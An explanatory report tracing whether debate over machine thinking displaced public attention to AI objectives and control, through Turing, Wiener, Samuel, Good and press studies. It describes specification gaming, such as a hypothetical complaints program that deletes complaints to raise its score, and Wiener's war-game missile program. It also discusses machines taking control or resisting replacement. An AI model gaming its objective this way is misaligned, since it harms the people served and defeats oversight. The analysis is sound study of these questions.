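# Did the debate over whether machines can think lead the public to neglect AI goals and control?

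## Two questions about machines, and the claim that one displaced the other

Electronic computers came to public notice in the late 1940s, and people began almost at once to argue about whether they could be minds. In 1949 the brain surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson gave a lecture against the idea. Alan Turing, a mathematician at Manchester University's computing laboratory, told the London *Times* in response that research there would try to find out how far the machine could think for itself, as his biographer Andrew Hodges recounts in *The Turing Test, 1950*, part of The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook. For the next half-century, public discussion of computers and artificial intelligence (AI) kept returning to whether a machine can think, understand or be conscious, which this report calls the thinking question.

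The control question is about what objectives a machine will actually pursue, and whether people can foresee, correct or stop what it does. An objective here is the result that a machine's operation serves to bring about, whether or not the machine experiences wanting it. A common claim is that decades of argument over whether machines can think led the public to neglect the control question.

### A program that deletes complaints

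Suppose a housing company installs a program to handle tenants' complaints, and scores it each month on how few complaints remain on file. The program can send replies, book repairs and edit the file. Deleting complaints lowers the count faster than booking repairs, so the program deletes them. Its score improves, but the tenants still have no heating. A manager doesn't need a theory of consciousness to understand this failure, but does have to look at the scoring rule, the program's permission to edit the file, and whether anyone keeps a copy that the program cannot access.

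Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, described the general form of the fault in a passage that appears in *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015), a post by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on AI safety. When a system optimises a function of *n* variables but its objective depends on only *k* of them, it will often set the remaining variables to extreme values, and some of those may be things people care about. The housing program's objective depends on one variable, the number of complaints on file, and whether the radiators work is among the others. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) traced the trouble to what he calls AI's standard model, in which designers give a system a fixed objective and then find that they cannot specify it completely and correctly.

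Consciousness makes no difference to the analysis even when the stakes are much higher. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell asks the reader to imagine inspecting a program's code and finding that it will form and carry out a plan to destroy humanity, much as a chess program plans to beat its opponent. Learning that the running code also produces a form of consciousness would not change the prediction, because the prediction came from the code. The Future of Life Institute's *The Top Myths About Advanced AI* gives a simpler example, in which a person chased by a heat-seeking missile would take no comfort in the thought that machines cannot have goals.

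The two questions are not fully independent, though. In *AI Consciousness and Existential Risk*, the neuroscientist Rufin VanRullen (2025) agrees that consciousness by itself adds no danger, but he describes two possible indirect connections. A conscious machine might feel empathy and so do less harm. Alternatively, the algorithms that produce consciousness might also be necessary for the highest levels of intelligence, in which case consciousness and danger would arise together. In both cases consciousness matters because it affects what the machine can do or tends to do, so somebody would still have to ask the control question separately.

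### Turing's imitation game

In the best-known treatment of whether machines can think, *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) tried to replace the question with a game. At first all the players are human. An interrogator (C) sits apart from a man (A) and a woman (B), knows them only as X and Y, and has to decide which is the man and which the woman. C asks them questions and reads typewritten answers, so their voices can't identify them. A tries to mislead C, and B tries to help. Then a machine takes A's part, and Turing asks whether C will be wrong as often as before. Later in the paper a man takes B's part. In the version that most people now know as the Turing test, the interrogator converses in text and simply tries to tell a machine from a person. Hodges thinks the original game with the man and woman only confused matters, since winning it does not make the man a woman.

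Turing replaced the question of whether machines can think with a game because he thought it absurd to settle the question by polling people on how they ordinarily use "machine" and "think". He called the original question "too meaningless to deserve discussion". The game could be described in relatively unambiguous words, separated intellectual capacities from physical ones, and produced results that an experimenter could count. Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of making the right identification after five minutes.

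The question of whether machines can think survived Turing's attempt to replace it with the imitation game, partly in his own paper. Turing conceded that he could not "altogether abandon the original form of the problem", because readers would disagree about whether the game was a fair replacement, and he went on to answer nine objections. He took one of them, the argument from consciousness, from Jefferson's lecture. Jefferson would not grant that a machine equals a brain until it could write a sonnet "because of thoughts and emotions felt", and know that it had written it. Turing replied that by this standard nobody could be sure that anyone else thinks, and that people get by with a polite convention that everyone does. He doubted that Jefferson would still dismiss a machine as a contrivance if it could defend its sonnet line by line under questioning. He did not deny that consciousness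 was mysterious, but he said the mystery need not be solved before answering the question his paper posed.

Turing remarked that other objections, of the form "a machine will never do X", are often the argument from consciousness in disguise. He also considered the objection that a machine can never take people by surprise, which he traced to Ada Lovelace's notes on Charles Babbage's planned computer. His reply is more relevant to the question of control, because it concerns foresight. He said machines surprised him very often because he did not work out in advance what they would do. He expected a critic to respond that the surprise came from a creative mental act of his own and was no credit to the machine. He observed that this response led back to consciousness and "far from the idea of surprise", and he ended the line of argument there.

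The game gives the machine a goal, which is to make the interrogator misidentify the players. Turing expected a well-programmed machine to make deliberate arithmetic mistakes for that purpose, and one of his sample answers to an addition problem comes after thirty seconds and is off by a hundred. Readers mostly related all this to the question of whether the machine thinks. Blay Whitby (1997), in *Why The Turing Test is AI's Biggest Blind Alley*, points out that Turing described a game and that commentators soon turned it into a test, as if he had offered a working definition of intelligence. Whitby thought any useful definition would include the ability to form clear goals, and he adds that the test does not suggest this ability at all.

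Machines now do well at the Turing test. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had participants hold five-minute conversations with a person and a program at the same time. Participants took GPT-4.5, instructed to adopt a humanlike persona, for the human 73 per cent of the time. Their 27 per cent accuracy was far below the maximum Turing had predicted. They took ELIZA, a chat program from the 1960s, for the human 23 per cent of the time. In *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), a Finnish study of 36 games, judges ended up right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided 3 times. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2025) followed Turing's instructions more strictly and found that only one participant misidentified the model. Settling this disagreement about procedure would not show what any of these models will do when someone gives it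 a task and a set of permissions.

### The claim in parts

As people usually put it, the claim runs together three statements that need different evidence.

1. From the late 1940s to the 2000s, the thinking question dominated public discussion of intelligent machines.
2. The control question got less public attention than it warranted.
3. The dominance of the thinking question caused that shortfall.

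A question can dominate a debate partly by getting more coverage and partly by being framed as the central one. An article might spend three paragraphs on control and still present it as a side issue. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* offers a small example of this framing. It discusses Turing's "heads in the sand" objection, the hope that machines can't think because the consequences would be dreadful, and mentions the worry that machines might dominate or exterminate people. It then says that finding out whether there are good reasons to take such worries seriously would be a major task, and doesn't pursue the question. That is reasonable for an encyclopedia entry on the Turing test, but control would be neglected if every venue had a similarly good reason to set it aside.

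It is harder to show that the public neglected the control question than to show that little was said about it. Neglect means that the question got less public attention, measured by space in print, survey items, research and institutions, than its importance warranted given what people knew at the time. There is testimony that attention was thin. Russell recalls that AI had always aimed at human-level or superhuman machines, with little or no consideration of what would follow if the field succeeded. The history *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* describes most thought on the subject before 2000 as extremely speculative. But hindsight makes neglect look easier to establish than it is, since an editor in 1975, looking at the programs of the time, might have judged that a little speculation was about the right amount.

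The causal statement could be false even if the other two are true. For instance, the control question might have seemed remote because machines were weak, while philosophers could still argue about minds in principle. The thinking question could also have had the opposite effect and drawn attention to control. *Irony with a Point* (Gonçalves, 2023) quotes a 1951 broadcast in which Turing himself went from discussing thinking machines to discussing machines taking control.

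### Who has said something like it

In a signed opinion piece in *Nature* in October 2016, *Program good ethics into artificial intelligence*, the Carleton University cognitive scientist Jim Davies wrote that "the fear of self-awareness distorts public debate". Carleton summarised the piece as arguing that consciousness is a red herring. Davies observed that headlines described Bill Gates and Stephen Hawking as worried about self-aware machines, though their actual warnings never mentioned consciousness. He added, without giving a count, that in news stories about AI threats it was "almost always the journalist" who brought up consciousness.

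Davies's complaint is close to the claim about neglect, but he thought misplaced attention to consciousness was part of the reason people concentrated so heavily on existential threats from AI. In his view, the thinking question increased public worry and attached it to the wrong cause. The Future of Life Institute makes much the same complaint about articles that show armed robots and suggest machines will rise up because they have become conscious or evil. VanRullen also calls the leap from consciousness to doom a common media trope. All three are writing about recent coverage, which appeared well after most of the period in dispute.

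Whitby comes closer to claiming displacement. He holds that Turing's paper inspired AI until 1966, distracted researchers from more promising work until 1973, and after that distracted mainly philosophers. But he thinks the paper displaced good engineering and a useful theory of intelligence, and his argument hardly concerns public attention to control.

### Three routes from one question to the neglect of the other

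If the thinking question did cause neglect, it could have done so in more than one way, and the possible ways leave different traces.

On the conditional route, people reason that a machine without a mind cannot pose a control problem, conclude that machines have no minds, and stop worrying. The philosopher John Searle argued this way in a 2014 review of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. He claimed that a machine would need real motives to set out to destroy humanity, that real motives require consciousness, and that "the machinery has no beliefs, desires, and motivations". Häggström, in *Does the ‘Chinese room’ argument preclude a robot uprising?*, grants Searle the point about consciousness but denies that it rules out the danger. A chess program that tunes itself by playing thousands of games may acquire a strong tendency to double its rooks on the c-file, which no programmer asked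 for. The program will act on that tendency whether or not it counts as a real desire.

If the conditional route mattered, influential people should often have inferred "no danger" from "no mind" in print. Surveys should find that people who doubt machine minds worry less about control, and experiments that change people's beliefs about machine minds should also change how much they worry. But the same reasoning makes people who expect conscious machines more worried. VanRullen describes the underlying intuition that conscious beings are free and beyond control, while unconscious machines are not. Whether this intuition lowers or raises total concern depends on how many people believed in conscious machines at the time.

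The competition route can operate without anyone reasoning badly. Newspapers have limited space and experts have limited time, so an afternoon spent at a symposium on whether computers think is not spent on control. If this route is right, when the thinking question gets more attention, the control question should get less, in the same outlets and from the same people. If coverage of both rises and falls together, as it might when a new machine or a film makes news, that would be evidence against the competition route.

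People may also hear the worry about control but dismiss it by association, because it sounds like a fantasy about living machines. MIRI accused both Searle and the roboticist Rodney Brooks of matching Bostrom to the nearest "evil robot panic" stereotype and stopping there. A column in the online magazine Air Mail similarly suggests that Hollywood may have lulled people into treating runaway machine intelligence as science fiction. It also raises the possibility that people already had too many apocalypses to think about, in which case other dangers, rather than the question of whether machines can think, would have competed for their attention.

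The association route predicts that the control question will appear in print, perhaps often, but alongside Frankenstein or a robot revolt, and that critics will dismiss it by comparing it to such stories instead of answering the argument. Finding many stories about rebellious machines would therefore count against the competition route but not the association route. However, Mary Shelley and Samuel Butler wrote about creations that escape their makers long before anyone built a computer, so fiction alone may have supplied the image. The association route supports the claim only to the extent that the debate over whether machines can think kept that image familiar or attached it to computers.

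### What the evidence can show about a cause

Nobody can rerun the period from 1950 to 2000 without the Turing test, so all the evidence on the causal statement is indirect. A text can show that an argument was available at a given date, and sometimes that its author drew the inference that the conditional route requires, but not how many readers agreed. Counts of press coverage give volume and timing, and they can quickly cast doubt on a claim about dominance. But they depend on the search terms, and they can't show why an article was never written.

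Surveys record people's beliefs only on the questions that pollsters thought to ask. If pollsters asked for decades about thinking machines and never about controlling them, that would itself be a sign of neglect, but there would also be no figures for public concern about control.

Experiments are the only one of these methods that tests causes directly, but they can only be done on people alive now. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) examined a similar claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* and found evidence against it. According to the University of Zurich's summary, people remained aware of present threats from AI even after encountering apocalyptic warnings. This should lower confidence in any version of the competition route that assumes a person has a fixed amount of concern. It is much less relevant to the limited space editors had in 1965,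 or to the limited working hours of the few dozen experts they might have consulted.

Book reviews are a narrower but useful source. When a book discusses both questions at length and the reviewer has only a page or two, readers can see which question the reviewer chose to focus on. The reason for that choice may be unclear, since editors pick reviewers, and a philosopher of mind will probably write about minds whatever the public is worried about.

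## What Turing, Wiener, Good and their critics wrote, 1946 to 1965

In November 1946 the *Daily Telegraph* interviewed Turing and Douglas Hartree, a Cambridge physicist and computer pioneer, about a computer that engineers were planning near London. Turing, who was leading the design, said that asking the machine a question would one day, perhaps in 30 years, be as easy as asking a man. Hartree said that operating it would always take a great deal of thought. In *Can machines think?*, Gonçalves traces Turing's 1950 paper to the argument that began with these interviews and later drew in Jefferson and the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi.

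### Turing's first critics

Hartree disliked the newspapers' term "electronic brain". According to Gonçalves, Hartree thought it would lead lay readers to believe that the equipment could think for itself, when the designer and the operator had to do all the thinking beforehand. In 1949 he supported this with Ada Lovelace's remark that Babbage's engine could do only what people knew how to order it to perform. Hartree was addressing whether machines can think, but his answer also seems to settle the question of control, because if a machine follows its instructions exactly, it is hard to see what else there would be to control.

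Turing replied in a lecture in February 1947. He accepted that machines carry out their instructions. He said people had built the first ones to use as slaves, on jobs planned in such detail that the user understood in principle what was happening at all times. But he asked whether people always had to use machines that way, and proposed one that would learn from experience by altering its own instructions. Its users would lose the complete understanding that made Hartree's calculators easy to supervise.

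Jefferson delivered his lecture, "The Mind of Mechanical Man", on 9 June 1949, when he received the Lister Medal of the Royal College of Surgeons. *Clockwork Automata, Artificial Intelligence, and Why the Body of the Author Matters* (Crosthwaite, 2011) quotes its best-known passage, in which he asks for a sonnet or a concerto that was not produced by "the chance fall of symbols". Jefferson also warned, in a passage that Gonçalves quotes, that comparing human thought to a machine's suits some "political dogmas inimical to man's happiness" and weakens people's faith in religion. Hartree had given a similar warning in 1946, that the fashion for decrying human reason led straight to Nazism. Both men worried about what people would come to believe about themselves, and neither passage discusses what a machine might do once somebody had set it a goal.

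That subject did come up on 27 October 1949, at a philosophy seminar in Manchester that Jefferson attended. According to the rough notes published as *The Mind and the Computing Machine*, the philosopher Dorothy Emmet asked whether one can "put a purpose into a machine". Turing said that trial and error could do it. Later he described a machine that takes problems as objectives and works on them by rules different from the objective. Polanyi treated this as a point about logic, and Emmet then said that the vital difference seemed to be that a machine is not conscious. Turing replied by distinguishing conscious from habitual ways of doing a sum.

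A moment later Turing remarked that nobody could work out the program inside even a fairly simple machine by examining it. This matters a lot for control, but he was using it to argue that the mind might have a program too. Somebody asked him to clarify, and the conversation moved on to memory storage. The notes condense an evening into a few pages, so they are poor evidence of how long anyone spent on each topic. But they do record the discussion moving from a question about objectives to one about consciousness within a few lines.

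### The BBC broadcasts

In 1951 Turing raised the control question with a much larger audience, in two talks on BBC radio. In *Can Digital Computers Think?* (Turing, 1951), broadcast on 15 May and repeated in July, he defended the view that it is not altogether unreasonable to call computers brains. He argued that a digital computer with enough storage and speed, and the right program, is universal, meaning it can reproduce the output of any other calculating machine. If a brain is a machine whose behaviour is in principle calculable, a computer can imitate it too. He thought this would probably need a machine at least a hundred times as large as the Manchester computer, and a program nobody yet knew how to write.

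In *Can Digital Computers Think?*, Turing distinguished two ideas that Hartree had conflated. He agreed that a machine can do only what people order it to do, since anything else would be a mechanical fault, but said that the people giving the orders need not know the consequences. He compared this to planting a seed, which comes up whether or not the gardener understands germination. He used this point to argue that machines could be original. If a program did something interesting that its programmers had not anticipated, he would say the machine had originated something. He did not ask what would happen if the unexpected result were harmful.

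Turing raised the question of control near the end of the talk, among what he called the irrational arguments against thinking machines. He said many people opposed the idea simply because they did not like it. A machine that could think might think more intelligently than people do, he said, and even if people could keep it subservient, for instance by "turning off the power at strategic moments", they would feel greatly humbled as a species. He called this danger "remote but not astronomically remote" and expected it within the next thousand years, if it came at all. He declined to offer the usual comfort that some human quality would always be beyond machines. He mentioned turning off the power only in passing, and did not say how anyone would recognise a strategic moment.

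Turing gave the other talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), on *The '51 Society*, a programme in which a panel discussed the week's guest. He described how to educate a machine that would keep a record of its past choices and look up how similar ones had turned out. It would need a standard for judging those outcomes, so Turing gave its schoolmaster two keys, one for pleasure and one for pain. In time the machine would also come to treat anything that had regularly accompanied the pleasure key as desirable. A mechanic would look after the machine and could return it to an earlier state if he suspected it had been operating incorrectly.

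Turing presented this as a way to produce intelligence, but it is also a fair sketch of how a machine might acquire objectives and how a person might correct it. He then predicted that thinking machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers", would not die, and would sharpen their wits by talking to each other. He concluded that at some stage we should expect the machines "to take control", as in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872). The talk ends there, without returning to the keys or the mechanic.

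The BBC liked Turing as a broadcaster and invited him to join a discussion, according to IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*. It was broadcast on 14 and 23 January as *Can automatic calculating machines be said to think?* (Newman, Turing and colleagues, 1952), with Jefferson, the mathematician Max Newman and the philosopher Richard Braithwaite as the other speakers. Turing refused to define thinking, beyond calling it a sort of buzzing inside his head, and preferred to settle which properties of a brain they wanted to discuss. He argued vigorously that machines could be said to think and answered most of the objections himself, with mild support from Newman. He found Jefferson "rather disappointing", according to Gonçalves, who regards the broadcast as the end of Turing's defence of intelligent machines in the media. Turing had by then told radio listeners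 that machines might take control, but the BBC asked its panel whether machines could be said to think.

### Whether Turing meant it

Historians disagree about how seriously to take these passages. Gonçalves finds that the literature portrays Turing in three ways: as a reckless Frankenstein, a childlike genius with a polite sense of humour, and a radical utopian. Jefferson suggested the third when he called Turing "a sort of scientific Shelley". Jack Copeland, a philosopher and biographer of Turing, chose "humour" as the first of three words to sum him up. The philosopher Diane Proudfoot reads Turing's remarks about machines taking over largely as gentle mockery of people's fears.

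Gonçalves agrees that Turing was being ironic, but thinks he was satirising intellectuals who might give up independent thought to protect their power. On this reading, Turing hoped that machines would come to rival these intellectuals and make their work ordinary, which would help to distribute power in society. Gonçalves also thinks that Turing sincerely believed such machines were possible, and finds the same argument in Turing's writings every year from 1947 to 1951.

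The May broadcast supports the view that Turing made a real forecast. He gave a timescale, compared the danger from machines with the much slower one of pigs or rats overtaking us, and said it could reasonably cause anxiety. But someone can forecast an event without warning against it. If Gonçalves is right, Turing half welcomed the prospect, which would help explain why he proposed no safeguards. Listeners in 1951 heard the control question, though they could easily have taken it for a joke about conceited professors.

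### Wiener's argument about purposes

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, discussed the control question much more fully. He had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In December 1959 he lectured on its social consequences to the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Newspapers reported the talk, and the journal *Science* printed a version in May 1960.

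Wiener's *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) begins with a view he attributes to the man in the street, that nothing can come out of a machine that has not been put into it. He said people often concluded from this that a machine must always remain subject to its maker and open to interference, and that many had therefore "pooh-poohed the dangers of machine techniques". So by 1960 Wiener thought an inference very like the conditional route was common, though he gave no examples or count. The quality people thought machines lacked was originality rather than consciousness.

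Wiener's own argument starts from programs that learn to play games. A simple program scores positions by giving fixed weights to features such as pieces gained or mobility. A learning program also pauses from time to time to review its past games, works out which weights would have corresponded best to winning, and plays on with those. Wiener reported that checkers programs of this kind could beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours. He argued that designers therefore lose any effective understanding of many of the steps by which the machine reaches its conclusions. He accepted that they might always be able to work these out eventually, but they might do so long after the machine had finished its task.

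People control things by feedback, seeing what is happening and then acting on it. A switch is therefore not enough, because someone also has to find out in time that they should use it. Wiener compared the operator of a fast machine to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles may be sound but who cannot stand up because he does not feel where his limbs are. Turing passed over this difficulty when he spoke of turning off the power at strategic moments.

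If people cannot intervene in time, they have to rely on what they asked for at the start. Wiener concluded that they had better be quite sure that the purpose they put into the machine is the one they really desire, "and not merely a colorful imitation of it". The argument does not require the machine to be conscious, or even cleverer than a person. Wiener wrote that speed and precision are often enough for machines to outdo people at a task.

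Wiener's most serious example is a learning machine that decides when to fire missiles. Its designers could not train it on real wars, because fighting enough wars for it to learn from would probably wipe out humanity, and the weapons would change in the meantime. They would have to train it on a war game, which needs rules for deciding who wins.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a side gains one point for every enemy missile base it destroys and loses one for every base of its own that is destroyed. The designers were thinking about the military balance, so they assigned no points to cities. Holding fire scores zero. A surprise attack that destroys 90 bases, loses 40 and brings retaliation on every city at home scores 50. Over thousands of games, the program shifts its weights towards positions from which a surprise attack succeeds. Officers who test it will find that it plays very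 well by the rules of the game. In a real crisis, it would win what Wiener called "a nominal victory on points", and the country would be destroyed. Nobody could correct the program by watching its results, so somebody would have had to notice beforehand that the scoring left out the cities.

Wiener's milder example shows that speed is only part of the problem. The owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum productivity and goes bankrupt, because by the time he learns that he should have stopped, he has six months' worth of bottles that nobody will buy. He had enough time to stop the factory but lacked the information he needed.

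Wiener also compared machines to slaves, which made his case easier to misread. People want a slave to be both intelligent and subservient, he wrote, but the two do not go together completely, and clever Greek slaves must often have dominated their Roman masters. Unlike a slave, the war-game machine does not need wishes of its own. Wiener added that the catastrophe Butler foresaw was coming nearer, and he illustrated his point about purposes with a genie and a magic monkey's paw. A hasty reader could have concluded that he was predicting a revolt. He developed the ideas further in lectures at Yale in 1962, and *God and Golem, Inc.* grew partly out of those lectures.

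### Samuel's reply

*Science* published a refutation on 16 September 1960 by Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written a checkers program of just the sort Wiener was describing. The core of his argument, in the passages reprinted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, is as follows.

1. A machine does not work by magic. Except when it malfunctions, nothing comes out of it that somebody has not put in.
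2. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, specified in advance, or else "subsidiary intentions" that it derives from these by rules the programmer also specified.
3. It cannot do any of this until somebody has instructed it how to proceed.
4. To believe otherwise, a person must either believe in magic or hold that the human will is an illusion and that people are as mechanical as machines.
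5. A machine therefore "does not possess a will".

To answer Wiener, Samuel must also assume that a machine without a will cannot act against its makers' wishes. With that assumption, his reasoning becomes the argument from lack of will. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) stated the reassuring conclusion in general terms, describing AI as "neither a myth nor a threat to man".

The fourth premise makes the argument depend on a dispute about human minds. Many people who think the brain is a physical mechanism would accept that human actions are mechanical in Samuel's sense, and Turing had told his radio audience that free will might well be an illusion. The lack of a will was also a familiar part of the case against thinking machines. In *Can Machines Think* (1952), the philosopher Wolfe Mays wrote that people usually regard a machine as something that "lacks consciousness, intelligence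 and will". Samuel used the lack of a will to answer a question about control. But even a reader who accepts all five statements can ask whether the extra step follows from them.

### Samuel's argument and his own program

The best evidence on that extra step comes from the program itself, which Samuel described in the *IBM Journal* in July 1959. It looks a few moves ahead and gives each position it could reach a score of the form

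*S* = *P* + *w*₁*f*₁ + *w*₂*f*₂ + … + *w*₁₆*f*₁₆

Here *P* measures the program's advantage in pieces, each *f* is some other feature of the board, and each *w* is a weight. Samuel fixed *P* himself. The program chose the 16 features from a list of 38 and set their weights, including whether each feature counted for or against a position.

Samuel's program learned by comparing its score for a position with the score it got by looking ahead from a later one. If the later score was higher, the first had been too low, and the program gave more weight to the features that had counted in the position's favour. It practised against a second version of itself, which kept its weights fixed during each game and adopted the learner's weights when the learner did better. After eight or ten hours of play, a program could learn to play better than the person who wrote it. American Scientist's *The Manifest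 Destiny of Artificial Intelligence* confirms that the program began beating Samuel quite early on. That was enough to test his argument, although the program was not a great player. *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* rejects most of the praise that a defeated opponent gave it in 1962.

In one sense the program supports Samuel's first premise, because he wrote every rule it followed. But he had not put in the knowledge that let it beat him. Samuel explains that he gave it a list of features without knowing their correct signs or weights. In one series of tests, the program found after 13 or 14 games that many of its initial signs were wrong. Samuel had come across some of the features more or less by accident, and they had nothing to do with how people usually play. "Put in" can mean that the programmer caused the result or that he foresaw it. The program supports the premise only in the first sense,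 and Wiener's argument concerned the second.

Samuel's paper also contains a very good counterexample to the claim that a machine without a will cannot act against its maker's wishes. He notes that reversing the sign of the piece-advantage term makes the program play "give-away" checkers, in which the aim is to lose pieces. With learning switched on, it can only get better at losing them. So one wrong sign would make the program use everything it learned to do the opposite of what its author wanted, even though it had no will and was following his instructions exactly.

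A footnote to the paper describes a subtler failure. The learning rule rewards scores that agree with the scores the program gets later by looking ahead. A score that never changes agrees perfectly, so the program could have satisfied the rule by counting the squares on the board, a number that is the same in every position and has nothing to do with playing well. Samuel prevented this by forcing the program to include the piece advantage in the score. He had noticed that the purpose he put into the machine was an imitation of the one he wanted, and he corrected it before it did any harm.

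Some of Samuel's mistakes did affect his tests. During one series, a programming error switched off part of the practice procedure. His first premise makes an exception for malfunctions, but the exception doesn't cover this error, because the machine was correctly running a faulty program.

Samuel's checkers program supports what Wiener said about learning and badly specified purposes, but it is no evidence for his warning that people will be too slow to intervene. Nothing was at stake in the game, and Samuel could step in whenever he liked. He usually had about 30 seconds between moves and got regular printouts of the leading features and their weights.

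Samuel showed that a program's objective comes from what people build into it, so a checkers program will not simply decide to stop playing. If a machine does harm, the right response is to look at the people who specified its task. But Samuel did not show that these people specified what they wanted, foresaw which subsidiary intentions would follow from it, or could discover a problem in time to stop the machine.

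### What Samuel thought twenty years later

Samuel returned to the subject in March 1981, when he drafted comments for the mathematician P. R. Masani on an older paper by Wiener. Samuel (1981) found that paper level-headed but thought the 1960 article showed "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation". He considered Wiener's fears "largely unjustified" because computers had contributed a great deal to human progress. In one draft he accused Wiener's followers of "flaying the computer for man's failings".

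Two decades without a catastrophe are evidence against predictions that one would come soon, but weaker evidence against Wiener's conclusion, which applied to machines that people could not interrupt in time.

In the comments, Samuel quotes Wiener as having written in 1952 that the dangers of the machine did not come from an independent will, and were "merely those of a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings". Samuel adds that this conclusion is still valid. Wiener could have said the same in 1960, because a war game scored without counting the cities also embodies a human stupidity. Both men agreed that machines had no will of their own, but Samuel took this as a reason to stop worrying about the machine, while Wiener went on to ask what such a machine would do with a badly chosen purpose.

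The exchange is a clear case of the conditional route. It appeared in a leading scientific journal, and Samuel was the person best placed to know how learning programs worked. It is weaker evidence that the debate over thinking machines was responsible. Samuel had little interest in that debate, and he declined to discuss the philosophical side of machine learning in his 1959 paper. His first premise is essentially the rule that Hartree took from Lovelace and that Wiener heard from the man in the street. The rule accurately described ordinary computers, and people might well have found it reassuring even if Turing had never proposed his game.

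### Good and the intelligence explosion

The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, wanted to know what would follow if machines became more intelligent than people. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he wrote that the cliché that a computer does only what its programmers tell it had begun to wear thin. In a note, he suggested that people would tend to say a machine had made a judgement when its designers did not fully understand the logic of its decision. Much like Wiener, he expected machines to reach that point through reinforcement.

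Good thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. After that, people could probably build one with the intelligence of a baby at many times the expense, and one with the intelligence of the baby Newton for a little more. They could then educate this last machine, teach it how it was made, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Good expected "an explosive development in science" at this stage, by which he meant progress far faster than in any science before. He guessed that this would happen in 1978.

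Good's argument works only if each improvement leaves the next one achievable. He recognised that an artificial brain above a certain size might become too hard to organise, but he still thought it more likely than not that machine intelligence had no upper limit.

Good also addressed an objection that concerns both of the questions people were asking about machines. He thought machines could give useful political and economic advice if they were properly "motivated". A critic might say they could not be motivated because they do not feel pleasure or pain. Good replied that homing missiles behave as if they were motivated, and added that perhaps machines could feel after all. The missile example is enough to answer the critic. Good published it two years after Samuel had treated the absence of a will as decisive.

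Good had less to say about keeping such machines under control. He wanted there to be only one eventually, under the United Nations, because several might come into conflict. Yet he supposed that an American machine and a Russian one would decide to connect to each other, which he called a possible route to world government. He noticed that a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement, and suggested letting it improve itself instead. That might remove the machine's reluctance, but it would not help people correct a selfish machine. Putting the United Nations in charge would determine who gave the orders, but not how anyone would make sure that the machine carried them out as intended.

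By May 1963 Good had written a paper about building an "Ultra-Intelligent Machine", which is listed in a bibliography reproduced by Ptak (2011). He published the best-known version of his argument in 1965, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

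Good's claim depends on that proviso, but he did not explain how to satisfy it. He spent most of the paper on how to build the machine, especially on a theory of how brains store memories and meanings. The proviso also looks circular, because people would learn how to control the machine from the machine itself, but could trust its advice only if it were already trying to help them. Somebody would have to get the machine's objective right beforehand, as Wiener had said in 1960.

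Good found it curious that people so seldom made this point outside science fiction, and he thought it was sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously. He had followed the subject since Turing's first papers, so his remark is good contemporary evidence that there was little discussion of the control question in 1965. It also suggests that readers could easily have treated the question as fiction, which fits the association route.

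## What counts of press coverage show

Good's remark that people seldom discussed control outside science fiction was one reader's impression. Counting articles can test this better. Researchers have counted headlines, hopes, fears, topics and individual positive words in coverage of computers and AI from 1946 onwards. None of them counted both discussion of whether machines can think and discussion of control in the same articles, so their figures are better evidence of how little coverage control received than of why.

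### Headlines about ENIAC

In February 1946 the US War Department showed reporters ENIAC, a 30-ton electronic computer that engineers in Philadelphia had built in secret. At the demonstration it added 5,000 numbers in a second and calculated the path of a shell in 20 seconds, 10 seconds less than the shell would have spent in the air.

Martin (1995), in *ENIAC*, studied how the press described the machine. She used 43 newspaper and 5 journal articles from 1946 and 1947, and analysed mainly their headlines, because casual readers often read no further. She noted the nouns, adjectives and verbs that writers applied to ENIAC. The recurring images were a brain, a robot, a human, a calculator and a computer, and the recurring qualities were speed, intelligence, infallibility and consciousness. Martin argues that headlines like these shaped the public's idea of computers for decades.

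She doesn't report how many headlines fell into each group, but the 37 examples she prints, including one radio broadcast, give some idea. She lists 8 as describing a brain and 11 as describing a calculator or computer. One of the 8 calls ENIAC the "brain child" of a local man, which is really a compliment to the man. Only two of the 37 describe the machine as thinking. Most of the rest admire its speed, and none is about losing control of it. Even the article that called ENIAC "a mathematical Frankenstein" praised its speed and accuracy.

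Newspapers therefore compared the computer to a brain from its first day in public, but a headline about an electronic brain is very different from an article about whether machines can think. Martin also had to assume that the sample was representative, having found the articles among the papers of two computer pioneers, in the records of a lawsuit.

### Two science magazines, 1950 to 1975

In a 1993 article, Martin blamed journalists for the image of the "awesome thinking machine" and credited computer scientists with trying to correct it. Natale and Ballatore, in *Imagining the thinking machine*, think the scientists deserve more of the blame. They took 1,240 articles from the index of *Scientific American* and about 600 from *New Scientist*, and read about 100 from each magazine closely. They found that AI researchers, who wrote for both magazines, also promoted the idea of a thinking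 machine.

Natale and Ballatore found that writers borrowed words from psychology and biology to describe what programs did, and treated present failures as achievements that would come soon. The most common borrowing was the idea that machines can "think". They argue that it shifted the discussion from computing technology to psychological questions, such as what it means to think or perceive. No other study of the press comes so close to describing one subject displacing another. But the displaced subject was the technology, and Natale and Ballatore don't trace what happened to the question of control.

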